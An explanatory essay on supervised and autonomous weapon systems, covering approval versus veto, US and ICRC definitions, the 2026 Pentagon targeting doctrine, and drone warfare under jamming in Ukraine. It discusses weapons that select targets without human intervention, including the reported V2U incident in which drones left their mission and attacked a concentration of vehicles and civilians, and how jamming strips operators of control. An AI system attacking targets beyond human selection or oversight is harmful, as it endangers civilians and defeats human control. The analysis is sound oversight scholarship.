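# From decision support to supervised autonomous weapons: why human oversight gets harder

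## What changes when a weapon moves from advising a person to attacking under supervision?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies have used such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, it searches, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places without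 civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene.

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) now used in targeting is for decision support. These systems find, rank or recommend targets but cannot start an attack, and a person decides what to do about the targets.

Some military planners now want AI to start actions itself while a person monitors it. This is usually called supervised autonomy, or "human on the loop", where the loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a "human in the loop", the AI acts only after a person approves. The ICRC also sees militaries widening the range of targets and situations for autonomous weapons, which would extend supervised use well beyond the open sea and incoming missiles.

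### One attack, step by step

Sari shows from NATO doctrine that militaries select a target through a series of narrowing steps, though people often talk as if it happened at a single moment. For a target known in advance, political leaders first settle which kinds of target the force may consider. Intelligence staff propose and describe candidates and check how current and reliable the information is. Reviewers then decide whether each candidate is a lawful military objective, and planners rank the ones that pass. Before firing, the crew must still positively identify what is in front of them as the target on the list. When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff run a compressed version of this process. Somebody or something has to find the target, identify it ("fix"), track it, decide to attack it ("target"), strike it ("engage") and assess the result ("exploit and assess").

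A target's legal status can change quickly, as the ICRC shows with the example of a civilian vehicle used by soldiers. If enemy soldiers commandeer a civilian truck and ride in it towards the front, the truck is a military objective only while they are using it, so the identification has to be right at the moment of the strike.

With decision support, software scans drone video and flags the truck. Other software may compare the sighting with intercepted phone signals. Analysts review the result, a commander decides, and a separate crew fires. Real systems already do parts of this. The Pentagon's Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images, and Israel's Habsora reportedly checks whether a flagged telephone number is at a particular address before it raises an alert. Sari's test for decision support is whether at least one layer of human decision separates the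 software's output from any physical force. He adds that in some cases the person only confirms what the software has produced.

When an armed drone needs approval to attack, it finds the truck, proposes an identification, and tracks it while waiting for the operator's decision. It attacks only if the operator consents, and if the operator does nothing, it keeps circling or returns to base.

With supervised autonomy, a commander activates the drone over a stretch of road for, say, an hour and gives it a target profile, such as a truck with a certain shape and heat signature moving in a certain direction. When a vehicle matches the profile, the drone alerts the operator on screen and attacks unless the operator stops it. A fully autonomous drone works the same way up to the alert, but nobody is watching or nobody can intervene.

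| Step | Decision support | Approval | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software flags the truck, analysts look | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Identify | Analysts, with software's suggestion | Weapon proposes, operator confirms | Weapon matches a profile, operator may check | Weapon matches a profile |
| Track | Software or crew | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Decide | Commander, for this truck | Operator, for this truck | Commander, beforehand, for any truck that fits; operator may stop it | Commander, beforehand, for any truck that fits |
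| Strike | Separate crew | Weapon, after consent | Weapon, unless stopped | Weapon |
| Assess | Analysts, with software | Operator and analysts | Operator and analysts, if images come back | Whoever can examine the site later |

The most important row in the table is "decide". A person still decides something on the right-hand side, and the ICRC insists that the decision to launch a weapon and carry out an attack always belongs to a human. But a commander who activates the drone is deciding to attack a category of vehicle within an area and a period. According to the ICRC, such a user will probably not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

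The choice of target also rests on less information, because a headquarters can combine many sources of intelligence, while a weapon relies on its own sensors and whatever processing power fits on board. Sari therefore expects autonomous weapons to perform only the late, narrow tasks of selection for the foreseeable future, such as matching a possible target against a profile that someone else wrote. In the truck example, the drone may recognise a truck very well but have no way to determine who is in it.

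### Approval, veto and the meaning of silence

A weapon can move from requiring human approval to supervised autonomy without any change in equipment. The same drone can send the same picture to the same operator, who can still allow the attack or stop it. The difference is that if the operator does nothing, the attack can't happen when it requires approval, but it can go ahead when the operator only has a veto.

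An operator may fail to respond because they are looking at another screen or are unsure, because the alert arrived late, or because jamming cut the radio link. If the weapon needs approval to attack, any of these failures leaves the truck intact, even if it was full of enemy soldiers and the attack would have been lawful. If the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it, they all end in a strike, even if the soldiers had got out and a family had got in. Moving from approval to veto therefore means that the human lapses and technical faults that used to cause missed attacks now cause unwanted ones.

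Replacing approval with a veto can be the right choice. If a missile is ten seconds from a ship and the defensive weapon needs approval, the missile hits if nobody responds, and the target is very unlikely to be a civilian aircraft. US policy reflects this by exempting supervised weapons from a senior review, required for other autonomous weapons, when they defend bases and crewed vessels against sudden or massed attack. The case for a veto there depends on both delay being extremely dangerous and mistakes about the target being rare. Neither is necessarily true when the targets are trucks on a road.

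Requiring approval does not guarantee much by itself, because an operator can click "yes" to every attack without exercising any judgement. But a wrong attack still needs a person to approve it, whereas under a veto it goes ahead unless a person stops it in time.

### What a working veto needs

To stop a wrong attack, a supervisor needs a signal that an attack is coming, enough understanding to see that it is wrong, time to act, the authority to act, and a link that carries the order to the weapon. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). These numbers are invented, and real conditions are not independent, because a jammer can take out both the signal and the link. The example still shows that a supervisor's veto can be unreliable even when each condition it depends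 on usually holds.

Current US policy sets a minimum for the signal. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A supervisor of the truck attack would want more than system status, because a display can correctly report that the drone is armed, working properly and engaging without showing who is in the vehicle. The directive's paragraph on interfaces does not call for a view of each target before the weapon fires.

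The supervisor has to understand how the weapon behaves, including what tends to fool it, and know enough about the place where it is operating to notice when something does not fit. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on a military affairs site, says training should provide both kinds of knowledge. It also argues that human input at earlier stages of an operation cannot replace control during use. That position is stricter than the US one, and it makes human control depend mostly on what the supervisor does in the last few seconds before an attack.

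The time a supervisor has to stop an attack depends on the weapon. If a drone dives at 50 metres a second and the alert appears when it is two kilometres from the target, the supervisor has 40 seconds. If the alert appears at 300 metres, there are only six seconds for the supervisor to notice it, look, decide and press the button, and for the drone to receive the signal and break off. *Operationalising human control* concludes that designers may have to make autonomous weapons run at human speed. This is a real drawback, since speed is often the reason for wanting autonomy.

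Authority is less technical and easier to overlook. A supervisor who must call a superior before aborting, or who expects to get in trouble for every target that gets away, does not have a six-second veto, even if the display offers one. A supervisor may also be allowed to intervene without being required to pay attention. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objects to standards of control that a military could meet with a "kill-switch that you'll never touch". He wants the user to be actively engaged at the moment of decision. His objection applies especially to supervised weapons, because a supervisor with a veto sends no signal either when they have looked and agreed or when they have stopped paying attention.

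Of the conditions for supervision, the communications link is the one the enemy can attack directly. The Pentagon lists communications degradation, jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) among the possible causes of failure in these weapons, along with human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the list carried over from the 2012 version of the policy, so the Pentagon has recognised the problem for over a decade.

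### The duties that somebody has to carry out

International humanitarian law puts three main duties on people who attack. *Distinction* requires them to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only the fighters and military objects. It also protects fighters who have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack when the attackers should expect harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. *Precautions* require them to take practical care beforehand, above all by doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not.

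These duties apply to the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, and do not refer to loops or levels of automation. The ICRC holds that those people cannot hand the legal judgement to a machine. A veto makes that judgement harder because it has to be made earlier. In the truck example, an operator who must approve the attack looks at one vehicle and asks whether it is carrying soldiers and who is standing beside it. Under supervised autonomy, the commander has to ask those questions when activating the weapon, about a vehicle that has not yet appeared.

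In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when the weapon is activated, because that is the last point at which it depends on a person. Commanders must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period of its use, and allow for foreseeable changes. They can do this only if they keep the number of possible strikes small. The ICRC recommends that states ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and confine others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars, in places without civilians. A commandeered truck would be off limits because it has the same shape as a truck full of people fleeing.

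Sari disagrees about the timing. He divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and picking out the individual object that the weapon will hit. No one can finish the last part until the object appears, so he argues that the duty to verify continues after activation. This also delays the proportionality assessment, which comes after verification, because staff cannot weigh the harm to bystanders around a target that nobody has yet identified.

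On Sari's reading, some of what the law requires must be done after activation, and in a supervised weapon only the software and the supervisor can do it. This gives the supervisor a legal function that a purely formal supervisor would not perform. On the ICRC's reading, a good supervisor is an extra safeguard but cannot make an overly broad activation lawful. Both readings give the supervisor more to do than monitor the weapon's status.

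### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The US military has now described in its doctrine how a person's role moves from starting an attack to monitoring it. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to fire at. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News reviewed the changes in a report that NDTV republished. The latest public version dates from 2018.

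In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the Pentagon describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisions a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

In the document, the Pentagon also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but the revision does not supply them. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects, timing and compliance with the law of war, whatever tool they use.

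When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision came out of a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of future conditions.

The reply and the doctrine may both be accurate, since one concerns the present and the other the future. But the reply goes further than US policy requires. Before the 2023 update, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and never uses the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't use the phrase either. Because the Phalanx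 selects and strikes targets, the official's sentence is true only if "AI technologies" excludes older, rule-based automation of that kind. The ICRC, however, counts a weapon as autonomous whether or not it uses AI.

Bloomberg's quotations do not make clear what "actions" and "monitoring" mean. "Actions" could mean attacks, or tasks such as sending a drone for a second look. "Monitoring" could mean a veto before the strike or a report after it. Outsiders cannot settle either point while the text stays unpublished.

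### How the definitions divide the field

Directive 3000.09 contains three categories, and their relation to each other is easy to get wrong. An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is a kind of autonomous weapon, one whose design lets operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A *semi-autonomous weapon system* "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. (In 2023 the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch noticed, but it defines an operator as a person.)

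A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. For some homing missiles, whether this condition is met depends on how crews use them. A "lock-on-after-launch" missile switches on its seeker in flight, when the operator is no longer choosing targets. The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only targets an operator selected are in the seeker's view. A careless crew could therefore use the same missile in an attack that no longer fits the definition.

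Under the wording for supervised weapons, the operator must be able to end an engagement before *unacceptable* damage occurs, which allows for some damage first. This makes sense for a gun that fires at a stream of missiles, because the operator can see the first bursts go astray and shut the system down. But if a drone strikes only once, a supervisor who reacts to its first mistake has no later strike to stop.

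The ICRC also defines autonomous weapons by their capacity to select and engage targets without human intervention, but it specifies how they do so. After activation, the weapon's sensors compare information from the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement or radar emissions, with a generalised target profile, and a match triggers the use of force. This definition covers even simple devices such as landmines, which a footstep or a vehicle sets off, whereas the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 excludes mines. The ICRC's definition excludes decision support, as well as weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already defined.

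Despite these differences, the two bodies agree that a weapon is still autonomous if a person can veto its attacks. The Phalanx is therefore an autonomous weapon even with its operator at the console. Supervision restricts how a military uses the weapon's autonomy but does not remove its capacity to act autonomously. Sari complicates both definitions by pointing out that the machine never does all of the "selection", because a person chooses the category of target and the weapon finds a member of it. He thinks a definition should concentrate on how operator and system divide the task.

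Engineers had been working on that division long before the lawyers. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels. In the form that later researchers usually cite, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
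4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

Decision support covers levels two to four of the scale. At level five the system needs a person's approval to act, and at level six it acts unless a person vetoes it, so the central change is a single level. The phrase "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" is ambiguous because it fits both levels six and seven. The monitor's job is very different at level seven, where they learn about the first attack only after it has happened.

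A single scale of automation levels cannot show which task the computer has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A system like Maven automates much of the acquisition and analysis and leaves the action to people. The drone that needs a person's approval to attack automates acquisition, most of the analysis and all of the implementation, but automates the decision only to level five.

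A supervisor's ability to make an independent judgment about a veto depends on the earlier functions. Two drones could both be at level six for the decision on the ten-level scale, but one sends raw video of the truck and the other sends a map symbol marked "hostile vehicle, 94%". With only the symbol, the supervisor has no separate evidence to check the machine's conclusion against, and so has little basis for a veto. Parasuraman and his co-authors also observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can impose new coordination demands on the operator. Supervising is a new task, and a person who was good at finding trucks may not be good at it.

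Neither scale covers how far the weapon may range, how long it may operate, or who else is there. A gun on a destroyer and a drone over a town can both be level six. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and duration address these factors, and are probably a better guide to the risk to civilians than the level is.

### Four hard cases

The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, loiters over an area, detects enemy radar emissions, and attacks the source. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The glossary of Directive 3000.09 supports this, because the operator picks a type of target (radars that transmit in a certain way) and the Pentagon states there that a type of target is not a "specific target group". The ICRC's definition gives the same result, because a signal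 triggers the attack and the target profile is general. The Harpy is far from most people's picture of an autonomous weapon, since it needs no modern AI and attacks objects that are military by nature. Still, states crossed the technical threshold more than thirty years ago for targets that can be found by their own emissions.

The Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, is a harder case because the facts are in dispute. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported on weapons in Libya's civil war. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the British campaign group Article 36, quotes the panel as saying that the systems' operators had programmed them to attack without any data connection, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". According to Just Security, the reported targets were logistics convoys and retreating forces. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone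 acted autonomously and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes in full.

Without a data link, nobody could have vetoed the attack once the drone was on its way, but an operator could still have chosen the target beforehand. If an operator had marked a particular vehicle before the connection dropped, the Pentagon would call the attack semi-autonomous, much like one with a fire-and-forget missile. If the drone went looking for anything that matched a profile, the attack was autonomous. The panel's word "find" suggests an autonomous attack, but it describes what the weapons could do, which is weaker evidence than an account of a particular strike. Given that and the maker's denial, autonomous attacks on people may have occurred in Libya, but the public record does not establish that they did.

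In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The Pentagon gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, so the operation is semi-autonomous at launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

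Just Security finds the policy unclear about how tightly bounded a group must be. Under the directive's glossary, a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not count as a specific target group, so the drones would not remain semi-autonomous if they fell back on attacking any tank of that model in the area. It remains unclear whether the same tanks, now hidden separately, are still the group the operator chose. In practice, that depends on whether the drones can tell those tanks from others of the same model nearby. They may be able to if they followed each vehicle continuously as the formation broke up. If they instead arrive and search, they are matching a profile, and the tanks' movement has shifted the weapon from the semi-autonomous to the autonomous category in mid-flight.

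Under Pentagon rules, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Drones can get that input only if they can still reach the operator. The 2012 version of the directive explicitly required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select and engage new targets that no operator had chosen after losing communications. The 2023 version does not repeat that sentence. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, since a weapon intended to pick new targets when the link drops would not meet it, but designers now have to infer the rule.

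A military can run a weapon at a lower level of autonomy than its hardware allows, and the Altius drones, made by the US company Anduril, appear to be an example. According to Just Security, the Altius 600 and 700 can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm using Anduril's Lattice software platform. Anduril has marketed them with an "operator on the loop", which would make them supervised autonomous weapons. But in a 2023 interview its chief executive said the operator makes the final call once the drone has found a possible target. The drone is therefore technically capable of level six or above but reportedly runs at level five. This evidence comes from the company's marketing and its chief executive, so it is a better guide to how Anduril intends the drones to be used than to how every unit uses them.

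The difference between approving attacks and vetoing them can be a single line of software. A drone might prompt its operator for a decision and start a ten-second timer. If the software breaks off the attack when no answer comes, the operator's role is to approve attacks; if it proceeds, the operator's role is to veto them. The airframe, warhead, camera and screen are the same in both cases. The Pentagon accounts for this by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when it decides which weapons need senior approval. It also forbids commanders to modify or use weapons outside their approved category without going back for that approval. These rules govern conduct inside only one military, and someone who examined a captured drone's wings and warhead could not tell which way its timer had been set.

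## Why does jamming push weapons to act without their operators?

A remotely piloted drone usually depends on three radio signals. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, another carries video back, and a third, from navigation satellites such as GPS, gives the drone its position. A jammer transmits strong noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can't pick out the real signal. Without commands and video, the pilot can't steer or see, and without satellite navigation the drone may be unable to determine its position.

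Ukraine is the best place to study the problem because both sides jam heavily. For *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and US manufacturers. The interviewees described two Russian methods. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and larger stations with powerful generators cover much wider areas. Links also fail without jamming because hills and buildings block radio waves. The Hornet, a strike drone whose operator controls it through the Starlink satellite network, sometimes loses its connection when it dives steeply, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider.

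A portable jammer beside a tank cuts the link between an attacking drone and its pilot only near the end of the flight. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. A pilot who cannot steer during those seconds will often miss, especially if the tank is moving. If software on the drone starts following the tank before the drone enters the jammed zone, the jammer no longer protects the tank, but the pilot still can't call off the attack in those 11 seconds.

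### From holding course to choosing a target

Engineers have moved the pilot's tasks onto the drone one by one, and the simplest is holding course. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting module, shows the pilot how much noise is interfering with the signal. The pilot can then switch on a kind of cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed the jamming. More capable drones find their position by comparing roads, rivers and other features with stored satellite images, as Ukraine's defence ministry explains in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). These functions replace manual steering and GPS, but a person still chooses the target.

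The next task is following a target that the operator has chosen, which is usually called target lock or last-mile navigation. When The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated this for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone. The module that does this costs about $50 to $100.

Russia's Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood, has a similar function. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), the drone's software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background and does not classify it as a tank or anything else. Only the operator can judge what the target is, and only before the lock.

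A tracker can lose its target when, for example, a truck drives behind trees. Software can then try to find the truck again, but if two trucks come out on the other side, the software may pick the wrong one, and with the link down nobody will know. As with the scattered tanks, the weapon may then accidentally attack a target that no human selected.

When a drone is designed to search for a target itself, the operator chooses an area and perhaps a type of target, but not the particular object. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says an operator can guide a drone to the right area, where it can search for and identify a target even if contact is lost. The Ukrainian company ZIR System told CSIS that it is working towards software that can fly a drone, detect targets and engage them by itself.

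Jamming creates the most pressure to let software choose the target when the target is mobile and the link fails before anyone has found it. If an operator can find and mark the target before the link fails, software only has to guide the weapon to it. A drone sent to hit an oil refinery can cross a wide belt of jamming with a stored map, because a person picked the refinery before launch and its location is fixed.

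### How much final guidance improves the hit rate

In CSIS interviews, people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. An attack that used to take eight or nine drones can then take one or two. These figures are estimates, and some of the people who gave them sell the equipment. An attack counts as a success if the drone lands within what operators call a reasonable radius of the target, so a successful attack may disable a tank without destroying it.

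The improvement depends on how skilled the previous pilot was. Frontline operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time. A drone that succeeds 75% of the time is roughly twice as successful as those pilots and about five times as successful as a pilot who succeeds 15% of the time.

Jamming probably can't account for all of that fivefold gain. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate—yet human pilots remain superior* (2025) reports that jamming brings down at least half of first-person-view (FPV) drones, the small attack drones that pilots fly by live video, before they reach the target. If the share is exactly half, and those drones would otherwise have hit as often as the rest, eliminating jamming losses would only double the hit rate. The rest of the gain would have to come from correcting for pilots' mistakes and for the video delay,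 which can reach two or three seconds. The article also reports that developers claim an 80% hit rate, but that a National Guard drone commander who tested the technology in the field got mixed results.

In a more systematic trial, reported in September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a defence technology cluster, tested drones from seven companies, according to *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, an article on the news site Censor.NET. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target in at least two of three attempts.

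A drone with a true hit rate of 20% would pass that test about 10% of the time, and one with a hit rate of 75% about 84% of the time. Six passes out of seven therefore fit the figures from the interviews quite well. But each company had at most three attempts, piloted drones did not fly the same course, and the published conditions do not mention jamming. The trial is decent evidence that final guidance can hit a moving vehicle, but it does not show how much better the guidance is than a pilot in combat.

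The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number, and the increase could come from a tenfold rise in launches. One pilot told Reuters, in *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), that he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance.

### The V2U and Operation Spiderweb

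The V2U is a Russian strike drone with a warhead of up to three kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian intelligence has called it autonomous. Bondar reports that it carries a powerful Nvidia computer and a neural network trained to detect objects, and that it can search for and select targets such as vehicles.

The best evidence about the V2U comes from its communications equipment. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. An operator probably could not have vetoed an attack by one of the later drones. Someone could still have chosen the target before launch, as could also have happened with the Kargu-2 in Libya. The argument that the V2U selects its own targets therefore depends on its computer, software and reported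 behaviour.

In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Bondar sees this as evidence of autonomous target selection and group decision-making. But an operator may have redirected the drones, because the incident came before the wrecks without modems, and V2Us intercepted a month or two later could still communicate. Bondar also suggests that V2Us recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but says this can't be confirmed.

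At least the later V2Us can probably select targets, and the evidence for this is stronger than for the Kargu-2. But much of it comes from one side in the war, and it shows more about what the drone contains than about how any particular strike happened.

Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, also involved drones that lost contact with their pilots. Ukraine smuggled small drones in trucks to places near Russian air bases, and says they hit 41 aircraft. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones had software to adjust their flight after losing the signal and to identify and prioritise targets. By Ukraine's account, as relayed by UNIAN, some drones lost the signal and continued along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets.

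If nobody had marked a particular aircraft for those drones, some of the strikes may have been autonomous under the US definition. But people had still decided far more in advance than they would for a V2U searching for vehicles. Planners had chosen the air bases and the routes, and the targets were military aircraft parked where planners expected them, so an error was more likely to hit the wrong aircraft than civilians in a car.

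### What the supervisor loses along with the link

A supervisor's veto is least dependable where jamming is strongest, often around the equipment the enemy most wants to protect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, regards lost communications as the strongest operational case for autonomy, but argues that the risk of unintended attacks and escalation is also highest then because nobody can recall the weapon.

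A drone whose radio link is jammed may still see its target clearly, but it loses other information that could correct a mistake, such as a report that the soldiers have left a vehicle or an order to stop. Spoofed satellite signals can be worse, because a drone with a false position could leave its permitted area while its navigation system still places it inside. The Red Cross's proposed limits on area would then lose much of their value. Matching the terrain with stored images helps, but fog, snow and darkness can degrade the camera's images. The expert quoted by UNN warns that an error on a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger civilians or a drone's own side.

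The enemy also has good reason to put decoys and camouflage near the equipment it protects with jammers. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that machine-learning systems can be confidently wrong, without warning, when conditions differ from their training data. But CSIS reports that AI can detect decoys that fool people if engineers keep retraining it on recent data. A connected supervisor might make the same mistake as the software, but jamming removes the different kind of check that a person provides.

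It matters that software errors and link failures increase together, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a quiet area, suppose the software picks the wrong target in 2% of attacks and the link fails in 10%. If a connected supervisor catches every mistake, 0.2% of attacks go wrong. In a heavily jammed area full of decoys, the software might be wrong in 10% of attacks and the link might fail in 80%, so 8% go wrong, forty times as many. Testing software errors without jamming, and link failures without decoys, would miss most of this difference.

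### What a weapon can do when the link fails

Someone has to decide before launch what the drone will do if it loses contact. The main choices are in the table below.

| Setting | Military cost | Effect on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The enemy can turn back an attack by jamming, and the drone may reveal its launch site | No attack happens without a person |
| Loiter | The drone uses up its battery or fuel and is exposed to air defences | The operator regains control if the link comes back in time |
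| Abort by landing or crashing | The force loses the drone, and the enemy may recover it | No attack happens, but the drone could still hurt someone where it comes down |
| Continue to a chosen target | The force loses few attacks, though some will hit the wrong spot | A person chose the target, but can't respond if civilians arrive |
| Continue and search | The force loses the fewest attacks to jamming, but may waste some on decoys | Nobody chooses the individual target or can stop the attack |

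Some drones can respond to jamming in more than one way. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a KrattWorks drone that can return home when it loses satellite navigation or fly on until it regains the signal. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the US Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the link, but operators still flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

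The first three settings in the table protect civilians from an unsupervised strike, but they let the enemy easily stop an attack by jamming. With the last two, the attack continues despite jamming, but the operator can no longer stop it.

A force can combine the settings. A drone could return if the link fails before the operator has marked a target, continue if it fails afterwards, and abort if the tracker loses the target. This would preserve much of the military benefit while leaving the choice of target to the operator. Its main weakness is that the situation around the target can change between the lock and the strike. CSIS reports that automatic recognition now works at about one kilometre on average in combat, and up to two in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to reach a target it locked onto from 500 metres, and 72 seconds from two kilometres. Locking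 on from farther away defeats a larger jammer but lengthens this delay.

### Ways to keep the operator connected

A drone can also avoid jamming without letting software finish the attack. It can trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam and the operator can keep a veto until impact. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). But Bondar notes that the cable's weight reduces the drone's payload and endurance, whereas the Molniya's final guidance does not.

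Radio links can also resist jamming by hopping between frequencies, transmitting with more power or passing through relays. The V-BAT, a US reconnaissance drone, first relied on frequency hopping and stronger links in Ukraine. It later passed a test against seven jammers at once, helped by software that estimates its position without GPS. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that manufacturers have also shown modular FPV drones with changeable frequencies. CSIS cautions that relays are not always available or reliable at the front.

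Operators can sometimes keep control of a drone over long distances. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, flies parts of its route autonomously, but a person mostly steers the final approach, even to a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not tell CSIS how the drone stays connected to its operator. Claims of autonomy can also be exaggerated. ZALA Aero, which makes Russia's Lancet drone, said a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and some features of the upgraded Lancet suggested that it could guide itself in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the video of the strike looked more like a human pilot's work.

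Most drones in Ukraine had little autonomy when CSIS did its interviews. Ukraine made nearly two million drones in 2024, and its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones that year, about 0.5% of the total. That share has probably risen, given the tenfold increase in AI-guided hits. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic AI functions, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. But a Molniya operator still has to designate the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that the systems on the battlefield still largely have a person in the loop.

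The success of fibre-optic drones is good evidence against the idea that jamming forces militaries to let weapons choose targets. It is weaker evidence against the need for final guidance, because cables suit some missions much better than others. Strike drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres use AI to home in on targets semi-autonomously, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. At those ranges, final guidance will probably keep spreading even if pilots of short-range drones stay connected by cable.

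### When the jammer is autonomous too

Electronic warfare systems can make decisions automatically. A receiver picks up a signal, and software compares its frequency, timing and pattern with those of known radios and radars. The software then chooses a response, such as jamming a frequency with noise, sending a false signal, or moving friendly radios to a new channel. Machine learning can extend this to signals that don't match any known source, but it may make the response harder for engineers to predict.

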